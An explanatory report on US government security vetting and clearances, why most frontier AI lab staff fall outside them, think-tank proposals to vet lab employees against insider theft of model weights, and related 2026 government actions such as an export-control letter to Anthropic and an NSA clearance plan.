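# Government Security Vetting for AI Lab Staff Who Do No Classified Work

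## How does US security vetting work, and why are most AI lab staff outside it?

A security clearance is a US government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information, which the government has formally marked as secret. Soldiers, civil servants and employees of defence companies hold clearances. Most employees of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no clearance because they do no classified work. Since 2024, researchers, strategists, companies and agencies have proposed that the government vet some of them anyway. Vetting is the process of checking whether to trust a person with a sensitive role, and a clearance is one possible result.

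The proposals address a worry about insiders. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies them has the model. An employee who works with the weights, the training code or an unreleased model could pass them to a foreign state, or sabotage them, without breaking in. A foreign state might recruit that employee with money, coerce them through relatives in that country, or get its own agent hired.

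Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, told investors in a filing that people with false identities had already sought jobs there and that it expected more of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The filing also warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they joined. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so this warning is weak evidence that it has happened. The account of false identities is harder to dismiss because it describes past events. Former officials had raised a similar concern that summer, telling the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

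The best-known case so far is at OpenAI. In October 2026 the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked there as an engineer since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often dealt with proprietary research and the company's relations with government. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reported that prosecutors have also alleged that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox, photographed confidential documents and was affiliated with the Saudi government.

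No court has tested any of this. In October, Alfozan was charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. The complaint did not allege spying. Prosecutors said he might have wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. By late November he was out on bond, and his lawyer looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

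Even if the allegations are true, they would be a weak argument for government vetting, because the recorder was in a room whose meetings Alfozan had no authority to attend. That seems to be primarily a problem with physical access. Researchers drew roughly this lesson in DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, where they called for tighter controls on what employees can reach. Vetting and access control complement each other, and a lab might well need both.

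The labs' overall defences seem to fall some way short of what it would take to stop a determined state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a December Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale from the research institute RAND. A lab at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. Faisal's account is second-hand and rests on two unnamed people. It is mostly about hacking, although the scale covers every route to the model weights, including physical ones.

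### From contract to clearance

The US government vets people before trusting them with its own secrets, and most of the rules for private companies come from four texts. *Executive Order 12968, Access to Classified Information*, issued in 1995, sets the conditions for seeing classified information. Congress had called for such procedures in 1994, giving the President 180 days to establish them. Executive Order 13526 governs what counts as classified. Executive Order 12829 is the basis of the National Industrial Security Program, under which private companies handle government secrets. The detailed rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which implements Executive Order 12829 and relies on the other two orders for its definitions of access and classification.

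A classified contract is any contract, licence, agreement or grant that a company cannot perform without access to classified information, even if the contract document itself is unclassified. For example, a contract to write navigation software for a submarine is classified if an engineer has to read classified specifications to do the work. The term also covers the bidding stage, since a company may have to see classified information to price the work.

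Before the engineer can see classified information, her employer needs a facility clearance, which is a decision that the company is eligible for access to it. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions. The company must need access for a legitimate US or foreign government requirement. It must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of lawful conduct, and not be under foreign ownership or influence to a degree that would make access unwise. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat programme must each hold a clearance. The company cannot apply for itself, so a government contracting office or another company that already has a facility clearance must put it forward.

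The engineer's own case begins only then, and she cannot start it herself either. A sponsoring federal agency must initiate the process, and it makes the final decision (Congressional Research Service, 2013). The sponsor is the government body that requests a person's vetting, states the need for it and answers for the result. In practice, her company does the paperwork. It must first determine that access is essential to her tasks under the contract, and it must limit such requests to the minimum number of people, which affects any plan to clear lab staff in advance. If she is a new hire, the company can submit the request before her first day, provided she has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of approval.

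She then fills in the SF-86, the Questionnaire for National Security Positions. Applicants now complete it in an online system called eApp, according to the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net in *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. Her company's security officer reads the form to check that it is complete, but may not use her answers for anything else or share them within the company. She also gives fingerprints and proves her citizenship.

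The next step is a background investigation, which gathers facts about her from forms, records and interviews. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations, does this for most companies. The depth of the investigation depends on the classification level of the information she will see. One tier covers Confidential and Secret information, whose disclosure could be expected to cause "damage" and "serious damage" to national security respectively. Top Secret requires a deeper investigation. Investigators use automated record checks wherever they can and interview people when the tier or the facts require it. Some agencies may add a polygraph.

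An adjudicator then judges the findings against written criteria, Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which cover matters such as foreign ties, debts, drug use and criminal conduct. An older set of guidelines, still in the Code of Federal Regulations (1998), describes the task as examining "a sufficient period of a person's life" to reach an affirmative decision. Access must be clearly consistent with the interests of national security, so the burden falls on the applicant, and a lack of serious findings is not enough. While the full process runs, the government may grant temporary eligibility, normally for no more than a year, to a US citizen with no adverse information on file.

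If the answer is yes, the engineer signs a non-disclosure agreement in front of a witness. The agreement is with the government, not her employer, and is backed by criminal penalties for disclosure. If she refuses to sign, she gets no access.

Even now, she can read a particular document only if someone who lawfully holds it decides that she needs it for her work on the contract. *Executive Order 12968* calls this test "need-to-know" and distinguishes it from "need for access", which is whether she requires a given level of classified information at all. Under both tests, she must need the information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". Her access ends with the contract, but the government keeps checking on her through continuous vetting for as long as she remains eligible.

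All of this assumes she is a US citizen. A foreign national can receive at most a limited access authorization, which the government grants in rare cases where the person has unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. It never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. The engineer in the OpenAI case was a Saudi national, so he could have been considered only for this authorization, regardless of his record.

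### Clearances, public trust and private checks

The word "cleared", which people tend to use for anyone who has passed a background check, covers at least three different decisions. The differences matter a good deal for employees who will never see classified information.

Besides granting clearances, the government decides whether a person's character and conduct make them fit to do federal work. It calls this suitability for its own employees and fitness for the employees of its contractors. Some unclassified jobs, such as running an agency's payment system or handling tax records, could let an untrustworthy person do real harm. The government calls these public-trust positions and investigates the people in them more closely. A favourable decision lets someone do the job but doesn't give them access to classified information.

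Clearances and fitness decisions are easy to confuse because the investigations behind them overlap. Under Part 117, the same tier of investigation is used for access to Secret information and for positions of moderate risk, so two people could go through much the same investigation, one for a clearance and the other for a fitness decision. Both apply only to people who work for the government in some capacity, so neither covers someone who trains a commercial chatbot.

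Staff outside the government system are vetted only by their employer. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and it has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that watch its own staff, as Constantin reports. OpenAI made a former FBI official its head of corporate security in 2025 and has hired from the CIA. In some respects a company can go further than the government does, since it can see what an employee does on its network every day. It can also ask questions and check references and commercial records, but it cannot search the files of the FBI or the intelligence agencies. Those files may be the only records that would expose a false identity carefully built by a foreign intelligence service. A knowingly false answer on the SF-86 is also a federal crime, whereas someone who lies to a private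 employer usually risks only the job.

### Where the chain breaks

If the same engineer worked at a frontier lab, training its next commercial model, she could not enter this process. The lab has no classified contract, so it does not meet the first condition for a facility clearance, which is a need for classified information in connection with a government requirement, and no contracting office has a reason to put it forward. Nor can the lab declare that access is essential to the engineer's tasks, because they involve nothing classified. No agency therefore sponsors her, no request goes in, and she never receives an SF-86, even if she is willing to go through the whole procedure.

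Vetting depends on whether an employee's work involves information the government has marked as classified, regardless of how much harm she could do. The weights of a leading AI model carry no such marking, even though stealing them may well damage national security more than leaking a typical Secret document. The lab cannot classify the weights itself, because only officials with written authority may originally classify information. A company can only carry an existing classification over into new material.

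Controlled unclassified information, which agencies must protect although it is not classified, also excludes information that a private company keeps in its own systems and did not get from, or create for, an agency. Part 117, the government's main rulebook for industrial security, defines "insiders" as cleared contractor personnel, so an uncleared engineer who could steal a frontier model does not count as an insider threat.

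Part 117 leaves agencies free to share classified information they control with individuals they choose, outside the industrial programme. For example, an agency could clear a lab's head of security in order to brief that person on a foreign intelligence operation. But this route is also meant for giving people access to government secrets, so it would be an odd way to check several hundred engineers with whom the government has no secrets to share.

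Some labs hold classified contracts, and their staff on those contracts go through the ordinary system, as the submarine engineer did. Their colleagues do not, because a facility clearance covers the company, and each employee still needs a task that requires access to classified information. If a lab adapts one of its commercial models for a classified network, the people who install it there will hold clearances, but the people who trained it, and had access to the weights first, may never have been vetted by the government.

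## Who has proposed government vetting of lab staff, and what do they ask for?

The main proposals for closing this gap date from 2025 and 2026, and most come from think tanks. All of them say the government should help check at least some lab employees, but they differ on which employees, which agency should do the checking, what should count against a person, and whether a lab could refuse.

### Clearing staff to receive intelligence

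Anthropic and OpenAI have made a different kind of request. In March 2025, while the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, both companies asked for faster security clearances so that some of their staff could receive classified threat intelligence, such as a warning that a particular foreign hacking group was targeting their systems. A clearance for that purpose protects the government's secrets but does not test whether the lab can trust the employee with its own models.

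The two purposes also involve different people. A lab might send a dozen members of its security team to classified briefings, while hundreds of researchers and engineers work with its models and never attend one. Clearing the security team faster would still leave the others unvetted. The purposes overlap somewhat, because the background investigation for a clearance looks into a person's character, and a dishonest security engineer could do a lot of damage. But this is a side effect, and the investigations would cover few of the people who could copy the weights.

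Sella Nevo treats staff screening and security clearances separately in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The paper is a plan for reaching the top level of the RAND security scale, where a lab could hold off the most capable states. Under personnel security, Nevo asks for screening of staff with access to sensitive systems. Nevo also proposes faster clearances for "key industry personnel", but lists them under counterintelligence, as a way for agencies to share what they know.

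Other writers do not separate vetting lab staff from clearing them for classified work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes government background checks for lab staff in sensitive roles, partly because companies otherwise cannot bid for classified contracts or see classified threat intelligence. That is true, but a lab could do both by clearing a small team, so it is a weak reason to vet the people who train models. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) discusses clearances for another purpose, bringing outside experts into government during an AI emergency. Those experts would be doing the government's work, so the ordinary clearance system already provides for them.

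### Who would run the checks

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025) gives the most complete set of options. It describes three ways the government could check lab staff, which differ mainly in how thoroughly the government investigates and how much it tells the lab.

The most thorough vetting proposed is a full security clearance. DCSA would investigate researchers in sensitive roles, even if they don't work on a federal contract, on the ground that their work is of national interest. The usual continuous vetting and restriction to US citizens would apply.

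In a partial investigation, DCSA would use only parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, and would not grant a clearance. It would share its findings with the lab, which would decide whether to hire the person or limit their access. Such an investigation could cover foreign nationals. RAND adds that DCSA would first need new legal authority, programmes and procedures.

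The lightest option is a name check. A lab would send the government the names of people seeking sensitive access, and an agency would search its security databases for ties to foreign intelligence, terrorism or serious crime. The lab would get back a pass or fail in each category. The Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Justice or a new AI security body could run the checks. The idea comes from existing schemes for port workers and a lapsed one for chemical plants.

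A name check would be the easiest of the three to set up, but it looks weak against a competent intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues point out that North Korean operatives have obtained US technology jobs with stolen identities. If an agency searches its files for a stolen name, it checks the innocent person the name belongs to and passes the applicant. The agency would first have to confirm the applicant's identity, perhaps with fingerprints. Even then, it would find nothing on a recruit whom no agency had noticed.

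Nevo proposes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks, design the screening with DCSA. Nevo wants the agencies to balance security against the need to hire quickly, but does not say who would run the checks. Gekker and colleagues list DCSA, CISA, the FBI's counterintelligence division and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center as partners for the labs. They call for formal sponsorship of clearances but do not name a sponsor, a major omission because nobody can get a clearance without one.

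Labs could also do much of the vetting themselves. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how much they could do. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the Task Force does not claim that contributors endorse everything in the draft. Every employee would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire. The lab would rely only on sources that a private company can lawfully use. For the most sensitive posts, it would also interview the employee and their references.

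The draft of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* uses the word "clearance" for the top posts, although no government body grants it. The Task Force does not treat this as equal to a government clearance. It wants protection against operations with budgets of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of a thousand experts. It calls private vetting inherently limited for that purpose and asks readers whether it could ever be enough. The revised text offers two routes for vetting people with unescorted access to the machines that hold the weights. Under a formal partnership, the government would investigate and adjudicate. Alternatively, the labs would run their own scheme, which could start without the government but would benefit greatly from its information. The Task Force expects the partnership to give the strongest assurance and says that it may need new law.

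In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) also want a private process, but because they think the government's is not good enough. They wrote for Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises on AI and national security. According to their sources, the ordinary Top Secret process is too slow and neglects useful information, including data from the dark web, phone numbers, advertising identifiers and foreign-language records. A private process would use all of this, and the government would certify the results.

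Their case rests on interviews with more than 100 specialists, most of them unnamed, and parts of the published text are blacked out. Readers therefore have little way to check their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. The complaint about slow clearances is easier to believe because RAND also reports a substantial backlog at DCSA.

### Which employees, and what counts against them

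The most widely shared idea is that the depth of vetting should depend on what an employee can access. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel apply this to foreign staff in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). They start from the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Companies in other industries manage this with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Khawam and Schnabel want every lab whose foreign employees might see such technology to have a plan that includes vetting.

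The problem had become pressing in June 2026, the month before they wrote, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

A plan published in Just Security would have labs check most foreign employees only for their legal status and against government screening lists. Someone who queries unreleased models, or tests whether a model could help build a biological weapon, would face questions about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial interests there. The few people who could move a model's raw weights or disable its safeguards would go through something close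 to clearance vetting, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and the government's adjudicative criteria.

In the OpenAI case, a review of foreign contacts might have revealed Alfozan's alleged dealings with the Saudi royal who tried to recruit him, if Saudi Arabia was on the list of countries and he answered truthfully. But he would have faced such a review only if his job gave him sensitive access to models.

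Thiergart and colleagues use five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access up to custodians of the weights. The lab would assign a level to every position and review it each year. It would rescreen people at the bottom every 18 months and people at the top every 13, which is not much of a difference. The levels diverge far more in what they demand of an employee's daily life:

- At the two lowest levels, employees sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and accept some monitoring.
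- From the third level, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- At the fourth, they notify the lab of travel and acknowledge that critical operations need two people's authorisation.
- Custodians of the weights also accept restrictions after they leave the company. Only they may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and never alone.

That goes well beyond vetting. Requiring two people to be present would restrain a dishonest custodian even if the background check had failed to detect the dishonesty, which partly addresses the authors' doubts about private checks.

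The proposals differ more on what to look for. RAND's name check covers a few categories of serious threat. Gekker and colleagues want the "whole person" approach of clearance investigations, which covers debts, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, employment history and social media, and can extend to mental health treatment. They acknowledge that not all of this would carry over to unclassified work. Harris and Harris go furthest, describing detailed inquiries into where a researcher's relatives live, continuous monitoring of communications, and employees handing over personal phones and laptops for review.

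Narrow checks are less intrusive but miss more risks. RAND notes that screening for terrorism and espionage might not detect an employee who is careless or simply wants money. Someone with large debts and no foreign ties would pass the name check but might fail the broader one. Whether that justifies asking a thousand engineers about their finances depends on how many thefts begin with an employee's money problems, and none of the proposals includes an estimate.

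The proposals divide most awkwardly over citizenship. RAND's full clearance could cover only US citizens, while the technology control plan is a tool for foreign staff, because export law does not treat a US citizen as a foreign person. A lab that adopted only one of them would leave a large part of its workforce unchecked. Just Security cites a count by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in which roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share whom a clearance would exclude is smaller, because some were Americans who had studied abroad and many others may since have become citizens, but it is still likely to be large.

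Harris and Harris would greatly expand the limited access authorization, which the government now grants to foreign nationals only rarely. That could help if the work were classified, as it might be in the national AI project they envision. They also argue that citizenship is a poor guide to risk, because China pressures people, including some US citizens, through relatives and assets on the mainland. Khawam and Schnabel likewise would base decisions on a person's contacts and conduct, and would not presume that every foreign national is a risk. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening standards for non-citizens among the problems they have yet to solve.

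### Who could refuse, and what follows a bad result

RAND describes vetting as help that labs would request from the government. It includes vetting in the least demanding of four policy approaches, which relies mainly on self-regulation and, in RAND's assessment, would improve security less than common standards would. The other three approaches are binding government standards, a security test for labs that sell to federal agencies, and certification run by the industry.

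In its advice for the AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that the government speed up permits and power supplies for very large AI data centres if companies accept strict security requirements in return. IFP lists personnel screening among the things the government should help companies with. The bargain would give companies a commercial reason to agree. Nevo argues that they otherwise lack one, because a lab bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security. Nevo would have the government build the tools now and decide later whether to require them, reward their use or leave the choice to the labs.

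Gekker and colleagues lean towards mandatory requirements, with statutory authority, standard criteria for which companies must comply, and clear enforcement. They cite Section 1627 of Congress's defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2026, which concerns security requirements for AI systems that the Pentagon buys. It would reach companies through their defence contracts, so a lab with no such contract could ignore it. Congress's intelligence authorisation bill has also dealt with AI security. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with clearances, took that bill as a sign that vetting would be "a central line of defense" for model weights. The site has an interest in more jobs needing clearances, and its worked example is a government-run programme, whose staff would probably need them anyway.

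Staff may feel obliged to take part in a scheme that their lab joined voluntarily. An engineer who declines to fill in the questionnaire could lose access to the models and be unable to do most of the job. The proposals hardly discuss this. They cover in more detail what happens to someone who takes part and does badly, but their answers differ considerably.

Harris and Harris make the bluntest proposal, an executive order that would let labs hire and dismiss people based on the checks, to protect the labs from wrongful termination lawsuits. An executive order probably could not do this alone, because such orders direct federal agencies and most of these lawsuits would arise under state law. Khawam and Schnabel prefer to limit an employee's access. The government would keep sensitive counterintelligence findings to itself and send the lab a recommendation about access. The lab might then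 keep the employee off certain weapons-related tests, or apply for an export licence and keep them off controlled work until it was granted. Khawam and Schnabel also want Congress to override a few procedural rules, such as California's law on background reports, for defined sensitive roles.

The table sets the main proposals side by side. Where a cell says "unstated", the proposal leaves the point open.

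| Proposal | Whom to vet | Who checks | Against what | Voluntary for the lab? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: full clearance | US citizens in sensitive roles | DCSA | Ordinary clearance criteria | Yes | No clearance; effect on the job unstated |
| RAND: partial investigation | Sensitive roles, possibly including foreign nationals | DCSA, with new authority | Selected checks, such as foreign intelligence links | Yes | Lab decides on the job or access |
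| RAND: name check | People seeking sensitive access | Homeland Security, Justice or a new body | Foreign intelligence, terrorism, serious crime | Yes | Lab learns only that the person failed |
| Nevo | Staff with access to sensitive systems | CISA and DCSA design the process; operator unstated | Unstated | Left for later | Unstated |
| Gekker and colleagues | Staff handling weights, code, training data or sensitive research | Adapted federal clearance programmes | Finances, foreign ties, drug use, conduct | Not for companies that a statute would define | Unstated |
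| Harris and Harris | Everyone on a national AI project | Private process that the government certifies | Family, travel, communications, commercial data | Not for those on the project | Exclusion or dismissal |
| Thiergart and colleagues | All positions, at five levels | The lab, perhaps with government help | Private SF-86; interviews at the top levels | Yes | Access suspended if monitoring finds a risk |
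| Just Security | Foreign staff, graded by access | The lab, with government help | Status, foreign contacts, clearance criteria at the top | Yes, with export law behind it | Restricted access or a licence application |

### Common ground and missing pieces

Most of the proposals assume that the government has information about foreign intelligence services that labs cannot get, that the people closest to the model weights need the closest scrutiny, and that checks at hiring are not enough because a foreign state can recruit someone years later. Several also warn that a heavy-handed scheme would drive away the foreign researchers the labs depend on.

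This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the proposals are closely related. Nevo is a senior author of the paper by Gekker and colleagues, and helped write the 2024 RAND report from which the SL5 Task Force took its security scale. Thiergart and colleagues thank Gekker for contributing to their standard, and Khawam and Schnabel cite that standard in support of graded vetting. Much of this is more fairly counted as one school of thought than as several separate findings. Harris and Harris have fewer ties to the others, but their proposal offers the least evidence that readers can check.

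Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, held a workshop, and had the experts rank possible security measures. The ranking is a rough measure of how much specialists value government background checks, and it shows modest support: the checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, and they disclose that several recommendations could bring it business. They do not name background checks among those recommendations, so the conflict of interest probably affects this ranking less than others.

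None of the proposals estimates the cost of vetting. RAND warns of substantial costs for both government and labs, and of longer delays at an agency that already has a backlog. An estimate would require knowing how thorough each check is and how many employees hold sensitive roles, which the proposals mostly leave to the labs. If the labs pay for vetting, a large company could absorb the cost more easily than a new one.

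Appeals get even less attention. RAND recognises that government databases contain incomplete and outdated records, which could flag an innocent person, and it asks for transparent rules. Neither RAND's proposal nor those of the other think tanks explain how an engineer could see the evidence, correct a mistake or ask someone else to decide. If the government gives a lab only a "fail" or a recommendation without reasons, even a sympathetic employer cannot tell whether the finding is wrong. The same mistake could also count against the engineer at other labs, since only a handful of companies do this work and they might all consult the same agency.

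The proposals mostly call for a legal basis without providing one. Nevo expects that screening may need exceptions to employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Gekker and colleagues want a statute but do not draft it. RAND mentions new authority for the partial investigation and names citizenship as the only constraint on the full clearance. That seems too optimistic, because an engineer whose work is merely "of national interest" still has no need for classified information. To clear her, an agency would have to find classified information for her to see, or the President or Congress would have to change what a clearance is for.

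## What has the US government done so far?

In 2026 the US government dealt with the trustworthiness of lab staff in three different ways. In June, President Trump told several agencies to offer companies help with vetting, which labs are free to decline. A week later, a mandatory Commerce Department order cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's two most powerful models without vetting any of them. In December, Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the government, was considering making some AI researchers hold security clearances. It is not yet clear whether the clearances would be optional.

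### An offer to willing companies

According to The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, as relayed by Just Security, officials had first floated a harsher measure, barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Companies objected, and Trump's June 2 executive order on AI did not include the ban. The order set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to work together on releasing new models. "Floated" could mean anything from a draft clause to a remark in a meeting, so it is hard to know how close the ban came to being adopted.

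The offer of help came three days later in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. Section 4(c) gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. They are the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who was to work through that agency's AI Security Center. Section 4(c) gives no role to the director of the FBI, who also received the memorandum, even though the FBI investigates foreign spying inside the country and holds some of the records a lab would most like checked.

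Trump required the partnerships but made vetting optional. "Assisting with personnel vetting" is among the things they "may include", along with threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems, security research, protection for data centres and the kind of technical support that defence contractors get. The four officials could therefore have met their deadline by setting up partnerships that offered only threat briefings.

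The word "assisting" suggests that the lab would stay in charge and an agency would supply what the lab cannot find out itself, much as in RAND's name check. But this is a guess. The memorandum's eleven defined terms include "steerability" but not personnel vetting. It also does not specify which employees an agency would look at, what would count against them, or whether the lab or the employee would learn the reasons for a bad result.

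The memorandum also gives the government no new legal powers. Trump made all of it subject to existing law and available funding, so it cannot give DCSA the new authority that RAND thinks a partial investigation would need. It creates no right enforceable in court, so an engineer who lost a job over an agency's advice could not sue under it.

Elsewhere, the memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end national-security contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, for instance by keeping the power to switch off an AI system that soldiers depend on. Accepting help with vetting is not one of those policies, so a lab could apparently decline it without risking its contracts. The memorandum's planned reserve of outside AI experts is also separate from the vetting help, since those experts would be assisting the government.

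### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The department's export-control bureau uses these letters to tell a particular company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. According to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models anywhere in the world, or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

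The Commerce Department worried about what the models could do and who might get them. Amazon had told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Reuters reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic disputed the danger, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

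Neither side accused any Anthropic employee of anything. The foreign staff lost access because the letter covered every foreign person, regardless of their record or length of service. Albergotti (2026) pointed out that night, in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, that Anthropic had many foreign employees. Some had presumably helped to build the models.

A ban by nationality is close to the opposite of vetting, which looks at people one at a time. It needs no investigators, so an official can impose it in an evening, but it doesn't cover Americans who might be working for a foreign state. It also excludes a different group of people than the clearance system does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations define a foreign person as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. A green-card holder from France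 could therefore have kept using the models under the letter's terms, although she could not get a security clearance.

The staff got their access back in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted for another four days. During that time, Anthropic's foreign staff could use a model that the government had reserved for chosen organisations, but not one that the general public had been using two weeks earlier. That is hard to explain as a judgement about the staff. In the passages that Axios published, Lutnick referred to safeguards against diversion and to Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards for releasing models, but he did not ask anyone to vet the employees.

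On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. By the next day, Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. A deemed export has to be a release of technology or source code, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer has received neither. The bureau had taken a similar view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which Mayer Brown notes are still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

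These objections are much weaker for some lab employees than for customers. The Harvard essay accepts that giving someone the weights themselves is probably a release. A future letter aimed only at foreign staff who handle weights would avoid the main objection to the June order, although the department would still have to show that the weights are controlled technology. It would affect far fewer people, but most of the vetting proposals are about those people.

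House members questioned the Commerce Department about the order, a new use of its powers, in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that it had not needed such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The agencies that know most about vetting people may therefore have had no say in it.

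The June 30 withdrawal covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so any lab could receive a similar letter about its next model. Labs therefore have a practical reason to want an accepted way to show that their foreign staff can be trusted, but the June letters did not create one.

### The October deadline and a new task force

The 120 days in section 4(c) ran out on October 3. By early December no agency appeared to have announced a partnership that included vetting, and no lab appeared to have said that it had joined one. Nothing may have happened, or a partnership may exist unannounced, since intelligence agencies seldom advertise such arrangements and the White House memorandum also called for a classified annex. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, which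 is one sign that the government does more with the labs than it admits. If an agency is already helping a lab vet people, the employees have no published rules from which to learn what the agency looks for.

The day after the deadline, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), lists some of the other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, in effect the government's human resources department. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The task force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. Trump's announcement,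 as the Associated Press reported it, included nothing about vetting lab staff.

The task force's membership would still suit work on vetting. Clayton's office sets the criteria for deciding who gets a security clearance, and the Office of Personnel Management does much the same for decisions about who is fit for federal work. Clayton also oversees the NSA, and VandeHei, a journalist, infers that the agency's unpublicised work on AI almost certainly influenced Trump's choice. No one has yet reported that the task force is involved in the NSA's plan for clearances.

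### Clearances for code-breaking research

The plan grew out of private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which keeps bank transfers, private messages and military communications secret. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal it.

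Some of this became public on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affected the security of some encryption now in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses. The companies were also restricting their customers' ability to look for such weaknesses in widely used encryption.

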